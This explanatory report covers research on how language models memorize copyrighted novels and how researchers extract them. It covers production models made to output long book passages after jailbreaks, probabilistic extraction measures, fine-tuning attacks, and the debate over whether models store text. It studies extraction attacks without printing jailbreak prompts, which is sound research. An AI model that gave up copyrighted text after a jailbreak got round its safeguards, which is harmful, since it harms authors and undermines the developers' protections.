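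In the main experiments, the researchers sent requests through the companies' APIs, which let a program use a model directly. When they tried *The Great Gatsby* in the ChatGPT web application instead, they extracted the first four chapters, which they had not managed reliably through the API. They left this smaller trial out of their results because it was only exploratory, but it suggests that what people can extract from the consumer product may differ from what the study measured.

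### Text that followed the books without copying them

About two thirds of the models' output, some 1.4 million words, did not count as copied. Some of it was copied text that the measure missed because the model had repeated it or put it out of order. Much of the rest was new writing, and the researchers noticed that, for all four models and every book, it often reused the book's characters, themes and events.

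The researchers' examples come from GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. In George R.R. Martin's scene, a tall, gaunt figure with milk-white flesh steps out of a dark wood in front of the knight Waymar Royce. GPT-4.1's figure also comes out of the trees, but it has pale armour and glowing blue eyes. Both versions contain the words "A shadow emerged from the" and then diverge. Later in GPT-4.1's scene, Ser Waymar whispers "For the Watch" and falls to his knees in the snow while his companion Will watches, as Will does in the novel.

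The researchers found these passages by choosing random places in the output and reading the surrounding text. They then searched the novel for phrases from each passage to make sure it was not copied. They did not measure how common such passages were, so nobody can tell from this study whether close imitation made up most of the remaining text or a small part of it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output for *Beloved* is 101,813 words long, slightly longer than Toni Morrison's novel, but 98% of it did not match the book.

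### Why the figures do not rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues say several times that the first table should not be read as a ranking in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized the most and GPT-4.1 was the safest. They refer to a paper that Cooper also worked on for the reasons.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss attack success rates, the share of attempts that get an AI system to do something it shouldn't. If one jailbreak works in 65% of attempts and another in 40%, the first did better in those attempts, which the paper calls a descriptive claim. The claim that the first jailbreak is better in general is evaluative and needs more support.

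They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the usual one. To conclude from these numbers that the new treatment is better, we would also need to know whether the patients represent the wider population, and whether survival is the right measure when the treatment may have serious side effects.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two numbers stand for things that make sense to compare. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second is measurement validity, which means that the numbers measure those things accurately.

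The book study doesn't meet the first condition, because its scores come from different tests. On *Goblet of Fire*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is its recall after a jailbreak and 600 requests, while GPT-4.1's is its recall after a jailbreak and a single request, because it then refused. Grok 3 was tested without a jailbreak, and using one might have changed its results.

It was reasonable to adjust the method to each model until something worked, because the researchers wanted to know whether anyone could extract long stretches of books from production models at all, and one success is enough to show that. Ranking the models would require a much larger study that tested them all under the same controlled conditions.

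In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated text it had already written, so the researchers tried nine combinations of two penalties that make a model less likely to reuse earlier tokens. Recall varied considerably between combinations. They picked the one that worked best on the first Harry Potter book and used it for all the others, although recall for some books, including *The Great Gatsby*, was higher with a different combination.

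This makes even comparisons within a single column of the table uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0% on the book the researchers had used to choose its settings and 9.4% on *The Great Gatsby*, for which those settings were not the best. The settings account for some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

The low scores are also weaker evidence than the high ones, because a model may have memorized text that it failed to output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much text can stay hidden this way. The researchers used the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, for which they could calculate the probability of any passage, and compared books from its training data with similar books it had never seen. They counted a 50-token passage from a training book as memorized if its probability was higher than the unseen text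 could account for.

Their thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage just above the highest threshold would come out about once in a sextillion attempts (a 1 followed by 21 zeros). The model has memorized it, but it comes out too rarely for anyone to extract it by asking. Outsiders see only the text a production model produces, so they can't tell such a passage from one the model never learned.

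Other methods can extract text that this one did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 10% on eleven of the twelve books in this study. But in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave it and two other models extra training. The models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of copyrighted books that were not included in that training.

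## What had earlier research found, and what has followed?

Researchers had been getting language models to output their training text for about five years before the January study. They mostly used passages of a few dozen words and measured how much a model memorizes on average, which did not show how much of a particular novel it had memorized.

### The first tests

The work began with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on web pages linked from Reddit. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with it, used software to pick out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and checked those by hand. More than 600 were copies of training text. This showed that a language model could leak its training data, but not how often, because the team checked only samples that looked memorized.

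Later researchers replaced the search with a standard test. They take 100 tokens of text that a model trained on, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The model picks its top-ranked token at every step, so it has only one possible answer. Fifty tokens, or about 37 words, is the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence of memorization, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find*.

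The minimum length of a match greatly affects how much text appears to be memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the passages from the later entries, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable writing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and that passage turned out to have been in the training data.

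By 2023 researchers had automated the search and moved on to models whose training data they could not see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, counted about 166,000 distinct memorized passages in GPT-2's output, compared with some 600 that the earlier team had confirmed by hand. They also tested ChatGPT. The usual methods extract little from a chatbot because its developer has trained it to reply to a message instead of continuing it. After a jailbreak, ChatGPT output training text word for word. The researchers collected whatever text came out and did not try to recover a particular book.

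### From one answer to a probability

In ordinary use, a chatbot picks each token from several likely ones instead of always taking the top-ranked one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that doesn't reproduce a passage on the first attempt might still do so on the second or third. The standard test uses only one answer, so it gives such a passage the same result as one the model would never reproduce.

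In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) still split a passage into a beginning and a continuation, but they proposed measuring how likely the model is to produce that exact continuation. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens.

Suppose that probability is p. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n separate attempts is then:

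1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage on each attempt, the passage has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts and a 95% chance in three thousand. Llama 1 30B has about a 35% chance of producing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on each attempt, so producing it would take fewer than three attempts on average.

Measuring this takes no more computation than the old test. The software runs the real passage through the model once and reads off the probability the model gave to each token.

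### Two hundred books, one at a time

The new measure made it possible to study individual books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied open-weight models in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, which first appeared in May 2025 and which the Conference on Language Modeling accepted for 2026. On the project page, they explain that earlier researchers had estimated an average rate from random samples of all of a model's training data, but copyright concerns specific works.

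Cooper and colleagues picked 100 of their 200 books at random from Books3 and chose the rest deliberately, including popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and computed the probability that a model would produce the last 50 when given the first 50. They then moved forward 10 characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. Across 14 models, they ran more than 3,000 experiments.

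They counted a passage as extracted if a model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it. To reach that threshold over 50 tokens, a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

The averages obscured large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of *1984*. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%, while its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%.

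The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each column counts only passages whose probability is at least the figure in its heading. All three models' training data included Books3.

| Model | Book | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
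| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

According to the last column, more than 40% of *Harry Potter* consists of passages that Llama 3.1 70B would produce at least half the time. None of the models had memorized more than a trace of *Sandman Slim*.

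Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Larger models generally memorized more, though not for every book.

Coverage also depended on how much text the researchers supplied. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% when they gave it 50 tokens at a time to nearly 80% when they gave it 800. The model had memorized most of Toni Morrison's novel, but it needed a long passage to continue the text correctly. This may help explain why the January study got so little of *Beloved* from the production models, which received only a short seed. This is only a guess, because nobody knows whether those models memorized the novel as heavily as Llama did.

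Even when coverage is high, someone trying to read the book this way would already need much of it to recover the rest, because every test began with 50 tokens of the real text. They would also have to try some passages about a thousand times without knowing which answer was right.

Cooper and colleagues tried to regenerate a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue from its own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their software added the next chapter's heading. With no other help, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marks for italics, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

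The researchers call this an extreme case, not typical of the books they tested, but it was the direct forerunner of the January study.

### Why the weights make for firmer measurements

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage, and this is as easy for a passage that would appear once in a million attempts as for one that would appear every time. When a production model doesn't produce a passage, the cause could be a low probability, a safeguard or a lack of memorization.

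The models in the 200-book study had no such safeguards. Cooper and colleagues used versions that continue a text and had not yet been trained to behave like a chatbot, and ran them on their own computers without filters. They also chose the rule for picking tokens, whereas the developer of a production model decides which settings a customer can change.

It also helps to know what a model trained on, as the researchers did for Llama but not for the four production models.

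A downloaded model stays the same, unlike a production model. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama produces the same text on every run with the same settings, because the method involves no randomness.

The open-weight figures are still incomplete. The figure for *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%, which shows how much a result can depend on the method even when researchers have full access to the model.

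### What the January study added

The study's main advance was the length of the text it extracted. According to PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models*, its longest passage is nearly 240 times as long as the passages of about 38 words that are usual in this research. A 38-word match is good evidence that a model memorized those words, but it doesn't show whether the model can reproduce a longer passage.

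Ahmed and colleagues also targeted specific books in production models. Earlier teams had jailbroken production systems and extracted training text, but not long passages of copyrighted works. The 200-book study had covered only models without safeguards.

Shortly before the January study, a Carnegie Mellon University project called RECAP also tried to reconstruct copyrighted text from language models, according to The Decoder. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, which the January study also used, as well as DeepSeek-V3.

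Ahmed and colleagues gave up some precision to get such long output. They could report what a run produced, but not how likely the model was to produce it again, so a recall of 95.8% is the share of a book extracted in one run, not the probability of extracting it.

### What exact matching misses

The standard test fails a passage if a single token is wrong. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues estimated how much memorized text this test misses. They accepted a 50-token continuation if adding, removing or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the original.

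A passage has too many near-copies for anyone to compute the probability of each one. Even if only two tokens may differ, and only by replacement, there are more than a trillion near-copies for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Generating answers at random and counting the near-copies is slow, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 answers.

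The researchers used a search that follows only the most likely continuations. At each step, the software extends each of the 20 most likely versions of the text so far with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most likely results. After 50 tokens, it adds up the probabilities of all the results that are close enough to the original. The search may miss some near-copies but never counts false ones, so the true probability is at least as high as this total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers.

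In their example from *The Great Gatsby*, the top-ranked answer from Llama 1 13B was not quite Fitzgerald's text, so the passage fails the standard test. But the exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and the probability is at least 71.6% when near-copies are included.

They then tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table gives the share of passages that counted as extracted under each rule.

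| What the researchers checked | Exact match | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| The single top-ranked answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Whether the probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (top left) found less than a quarter as much as the broadest test. Under the broader tests, rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the additional matches were not simply false ones.

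The gap was large for novels too. In *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 passages were extractable from Llama 2 70B, and exact matching missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the model could not produce the exact text because it draws only from its 40 top-ranked tokens, and at least one token in the passage fell outside that list. The differences from the original text were often trivial, such as a space after a dash. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, exact matching missed only 76 passages, which suggests that it undercounts most for large models.

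These results support the January study's decision to allow small gaps between matching words. They cannot be used to correct its percentages, because the two studies define a near match differently and the models they tested have little in common.

Some memorized passages are also too improbable for anyone to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with near-copies included.

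### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues used a much looser measure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* than the January study did, although their reported 85 to 90% looks similar to that study's headline figures.

The team gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training, known as fine-tuning, and tested them on 81 other books. The effect also appeared when the fine-tuning used only books by a different author. The researchers divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, prompted the model with a summary of each excerpt, and collected 100 answers per excerpt. A word in the book counted as covered if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in one of those answers.

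In September 2026, Cooper argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37, and many five-word runs are ordinary English. The method also creates many opportunities for chance matches, since the answers for one book total about 100 times its length. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20 and 51%, although no single answer contained more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt.

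Cooper's other main objection is that a model can piece together matching text from details in the summaries, even though Liu and colleagues removed any five-word phrase that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper gives the example of an invented novel containing the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip to the marsh, a good model could easily write that sentence without having been trained on the book.

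The team did not run the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training, which would have been the obvious check. They fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real books and reported that this produced very little extraction. But Cooper points out that for GPT-4o and *The Handmaid's Tale*, coverage still tripled, from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after it, while the longest run of copied words stayed at 18.

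The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes the breakdown by length that Cooper had found missing, and it largely supports the criticism for the typical book. When the models had trained on a different author, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, but it seems to show nearly the opposite.

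The new version also compares the test books with unrelated books and with answers written for those books, to help estimate how many matches arise by chance. These controls can't resolve the problem with the summaries, because a summary of one novel contains no information about another.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o did, though, reproduce large parts of a few books. Its runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. The January study had extracted only 0.1% of *The Hunger Games* from GPT-4.1, but that is a different model, so the comparison is loose.

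Cooper accepts that the long runs, some of them hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper had worked on an earlier study that recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in production models. The disagreement is over how much this experiment found.

Cost limits the result's practical significance. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500. They produced many fragments mixed with other writing, and putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book.

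Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the long runs. They searched two collections of web text totaling more than eight trillion tokens and found no exact match for about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words. When they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% still had no match. Most of the long passages were on the web in some form, so the search is weaker evidence that the models trained on whole books than the 90% figure alone suggests. It doesn't show whether the web copies were short quotations or entire pirated books.

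### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the January study, either on the same four models or on their successors. The fine-tuning study isn't a repeat, and it didn't test any successors. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also in the January study, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model.

Ahmed and colleagues retested the systems at the end of the 90-day waiting period and found that their method still worked on some of them. Repeating the study exactly was already becoming harder by then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by 29 November 2025.

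Replication by another group would be valuable because so much of this evidence comes from the same people. Cooper is an author of the January study, the 200-book study, the paper on near-copies, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* and the paper by Hayes and colleagues, and disputes the most prominent results from a separate team. The work has unusually careful controls, and the overlap is no reason to distrust it, but a mistaken assumption shared by all five papers would be easy to miss. Cooper also announced a break from starting new research on the subject in the September critique, so someone else may well have to run the next test of production models.

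## Why are some books memorized almost whole and others hardly at all?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet output nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, about a third of the fourth and almost none of *Catch-22*. The method partly explains these differences, because the run on the fourth book hit its request limit when the output was only half as long as the novel. It doesn't explain the result for *Catch-22*, a famous novel that had been in circulation for more than sixty years.

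Researchers have found that a model is more likely to reproduce a text when its training data contains more copies of the text, when the model is larger, and when the prompt includes more of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same size in every run, and every run began with a short seed. Of the three factors, only the number of copies can explain why its results differed so much from book to book, and it is probably not the whole explanation. Cooper and colleagues write that models memorize certain training data "for reasons that are not fully understood".

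### Copies, size and context

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the standard measurements in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion weights and public training data.

A random sample of that data would have contained almost no text with hundreds of copies, so the researchers built a sample with equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition. For example, it had 1,000 passages that appeared six to eight times and 1,000 that appeared 724 to 861 times. They did this for ten passage lengths, about 500,000 passages in all. They ran the standard 50-token test, giving each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage.

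The share of passages the models completed rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 5 copies to 50 added roughly as much as going from 50 to 500. The models only occasionally completed passages with few copies. Model size had the same kind of effect, and each tenfold increase in weights added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 tokens for the largest model. These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary training text, because the sample contained so much repeated material.

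To check whether larger models might simply be better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

### Taking the copies away

Text with hundreds of copies may differ from other text in ways that also make it easier to memorize. A better test is to remove the copies and train again, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

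The researchers used C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4, and others of the same size on two cleaned versions. They made one version by removing repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens, and the other by removing documents that were nearly identical to another document.

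Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. In the output of the model trained for one pass on the original data, 1.9% of the text consisted of copied passages at least 50 tokens long. Removing repeated stretches from the training data reduced this to 0.14%, and removing near-identical documents reduced it to 0.19%. The cleaning did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

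This is good evidence that repetition causes copying, because the models differed only in their data. But the models trained on cleaned data still copied some text. They did so more often when Lee and colleagues prompted them with the start of a text that had duplicates in the original data than with the start of a unique text.

Novels are probably harder to deduplicate than most web pages because copies come in different editions and file formats, and the best-known paragraphs also appear in reviews, essays and fan pages. Software that compares whole documents would not treat a review as a duplicate of the novel it quotes.

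### Inserting a known number of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how many copies of each test text were in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch and inserted these short texts, which included passages from Project Gutenberg's free e-books. They assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed other documents that matched it. Heavily copied passages on the web also tend to be famous, simple or both, but random assignment removes the correlation between those traits and the number of copies.

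More copies of a text led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies. Memorization began before the text could be extracted. In a model with 8 billion weights, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably easier to predict, but exact reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies.

The size of the rest of the training data mattered too. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Timing also mattered, at least in the smaller model, where the team tested it. By the end of training, that model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorized more when the copies all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

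Wei and colleagues compared how well two models memorized passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books when the training data held equal numbers of copies. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger, though they had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because people discuss those books more. This suggests that fame matters mainly because famous books are copied more often.

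The Hubble models are too small to show how many copies Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed to memorize a book. Even Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble dataset. Commercial models won't necessarily memorize less as their training data grows, since a larger collection of web pages may also contain more copies of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained the newer ones on far more text.

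### How often real sentences appear

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count the copies of a real book in it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies of sentences from six classic novels in the training data of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Sentences from the middle of a novel typically appeared tens of times. Twelve famous lines, including several opening sentences, had a median of 1,192 copies in the OLMo data.

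This may help explain why so many of the January runs began accurately and then drifted from the text. Each run started at the opening of a book, which is often its most quoted part.

The counts also varied between the two datasets. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in the OLMo data and about 10 times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo's and 14 times in Pythia's. These differences could be one reason models of similar size memorize different amounts of the same book.

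Nik Khah found that below about 1,000 copies, the number of copies had almost no effect on how well a model predicted a sentence, which seems to conflict with the earlier work. When the same sentence was more common in one dataset than in the other, the difference in copies explained less than 1% of the variation in the two model families' scores.

This is probably because the tests were different. Nik Khah scored sentences of only 10 to 16 words, whereas Carlini and colleagues first gave the model at least 50 tokens of the passage, which makes the passage much easier to identify. Nik Khah also didn't count copies with different punctuation. The effect was clear above 1,000 copies, but every sentence copied that often was also famous, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of repetition from that of fame. The Hubble experiment could separate them, but only up to 256 copies.

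### Why exact recall gets harder with length

These causes have gradual effects, but recall in the January study ranged from zero to 97.5%. This is partly because small differences in per-token accuracy compound over long passages. If a model gets each token right with probability q, it gets n tokens in a row right with probability qⁿ.

| Chance of getting each token right | 50 tokens (about 38 words) | 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) | 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) |
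|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99% | 60% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets each token right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 tokens on average, or 75 words. At 99.99%, the average rises to about 10,000 tokens, or some 25 pages of a paperback. An improvement of about one percentage point per token is therefore enough to take a model from reciting a paragraph to reciting a chapter. A few more copies of a book in the training data could greatly increase how much of it the model can reproduce.

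If the software always picks the top-ranked token, the table is still a rough guide, but q is then the share of places where the author's token ranks first.

The formula is a simplification because it gives every token the same probability, when the probability actually depends on the text that comes before. A model that has just reproduced ten pages of a novel has those pages in its context, which makes the next token easier to get right, so it tends to keep reproducing the book. Once it departs from the text, it tends to keep getting tokens wrong.

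So a single mistake doesn't necessarily end the recitation. In one passage of *The Catcher in the Rye* that Ahmed and colleagues quote, Grok 3 wrote "kick" where Salinger wrote "bang", then finished the sentence in Salinger's words. Almost everything in its context was still Salinger's text, and "kick" fitted the sentence as well as "bang" did.

A larger mistake changes which text is most likely to come next. Once GPT-4.1 had given the figure in *A Game of Thrones* pale armour and glowing eyes, the most likely continuation was text that fit this new scene. Each new sentence then moved the context further from George R.R. Martin's text.

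Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-zero score on *Catch-22* may therefore reflect an early wrong turn, not a lack of memorized text.

### Does a model need to memorize?

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some memorization is necessary for accuracy, rather than a defect that better training would remove.

The argument concerns programs that sort examples into categories, such as photographs of birds and of other animals. Real data has a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. A dataset may contain thousands of photographs of sparrows and only one of some unusual bird. Memorizing the label of that one photograph will help if the same kind of bird turns up again, and will be useless if it doesn't. One example isn't enough to show which will happen, so the best strategy is to memorize the labels of all such rare examples, even though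 many will turn out to be useless.

Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. He calculates that a program that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than the best possible program's.

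The argument doesn't fit a bestseller well. It concerns labels, not long passages of text, and it defines memorization by what happens when a single example is missing:

memorization = P(right label, trained with the example) − P(right label, trained without it)

If the training data contains hundreds of copies of a novel, removing one would change almost nothing, so the score for that copy would be close to zero. By this definition, the first *Harry Potter* book would hardly count as memorized, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet output nearly all of it. Removing every copy would give a high score, but a text with hundreds of copies is not a rare case. The simpler explanation for such a book is that training adjusts the weights towards the same sentences each time they recur.

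Feldman's argument fits better where a model has seen something only once, such as an obscure fact. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it, suggesting that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

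Memorizing common text can also be useful. Lee and colleagues mention that developers may want a model to know quotations from public figures. That is a reason to memorize a famous line from a novel, but not a whole chapter.

### Popularity as a stand-in for copies

The experiments above show that repetition increases memorization. The four developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can only infer that repetition also explains the differences between books in the January study, using a book's popularity as a stand-in for the number of copies in the data.

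*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) reports that models from different developers rank popular texts in nearly the same order by how accurately they predict them. The average correlations within three groups of models ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement broke down for documents that the models had probably seen very little. This pattern is some indirect evidence that popular texts are common in every developer's training data, though the researchers could not confirm it.

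In their fine-tuning study, Liu and colleagues found that the amount they extracted from each book was correlated across three production models, with coefficients of at least 0.90. Of their 81 test books, 80 were in Books3 or LibGen, a pirate library, so the models may well have had the same sources. But their measure counts matches as short as five words, so some books may score higher on every model simply because their prose is easier to predict.

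Sales are a weaker predictor. *RECAP* (2025) found only a "light positive correlation" between a book's sales and how much text its method extracted, and noted that the book's length could also affect the result. A novel can sell millions of paperbacks without being quoted much online, while a public-domain novel can appear in full on many websites.

The January study can't separate these explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* and 0.8% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although both are very well known. *The Great Gatsby* is in the public domain, so anyone may post it online, but it is also about a third as long, which leaves fewer points where extraction can fail. Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of the thirteen books, so the sample contains few obscure titles for comparison.

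Even a complete count of a book's copies on the web would not show how many times a model was trained on it, because a developer can train on the same file more than once. Cooper and colleagues cite deliberately duplicating particular books as an example of a choice that increases memorization. It is not publicly known whether any of the four companies did this with *Harry Potter*.

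## Do language models learn from books or store them?

AI companies have told the US government that their models learn from text without storing it, while some of their critics say the models only store it. The companies' claim is hard to reconcile with a production model that outputs most of a novel, but that result alone doesn't show that models don't learn.

### The companies and their critics

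OpenAI and Google told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that their models do not store copies of the training data. Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. OpenAI called the idea that models store copies "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and said a model's weights are only "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships between tokens. Meta also wrote that models learn patterns and do not store copyrighted data, according to The Decoder.

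The companies did not deny all memorization. In a later submission, OpenAI acknowledged that a model may "on rare occasions" output an exact excerpt from its training data, and called this "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study in which one model had memorized about 1% of its training data. The Office answered that even 1% may not be trivial, because that model was trained on more than 200 million documents.

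Training rewards memorization, even though developers may consider it a bug. Researchers use "objective" for the mathematical score that training improves, and "goal" for what the developers want from the finished model. Nicholas Carlini (2025) illustrates the difference with image generators in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. An image generator's objective is to reconstruct its training images, although nobody wants a generator that only does that. Similarly, a language model that recites a novel fails its developers' goal but does very well on its objective of predicting the next token.

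In The Atlantic, Alex Reisner argues that AI "stores information and accesses it" rather than absorbing it as a human mind does. He thinks "lossy compression" is a more accurate term than "learning". Lossy compression, used for JPEG photos and MP3 music, makes a file smaller by discarding some of the detail. Reisner also describes a language model as "essentially a huge database of contexts" with the tokens most likely to follow each one.

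In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Matthew Sag accepts that training compresses text in the computer science sense, but he says that "abstraction" or "learning" would be equally valid names for the process. We can't tell from any of these names how much of a particular book remains in the model after training.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the patterns in a model can be very general, very specific or anything in between, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text. They therefore reject the choice between patterns and copies. The U.S. Copyright Office adopts this argument and gives an example from another team's test of Llama 3. The test used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, then gave each remaining word more than 90%. General knowledge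 of English would hardly make "sleep" the likely word after "ideas". The model had learned a statistical relationship between tokens, as OpenAI says, but one that fits only this sentence.

### What storing means here

A model's weights contain no readable text and no index of titles. When a model recites a novel from its weights, it runs the same calculation for each token as it would for a recipe or an email, without looking anything up. The model has stored weights that, given the preceding words, make the novel's next word far more probable than the alternatives, thousands of times in a row.

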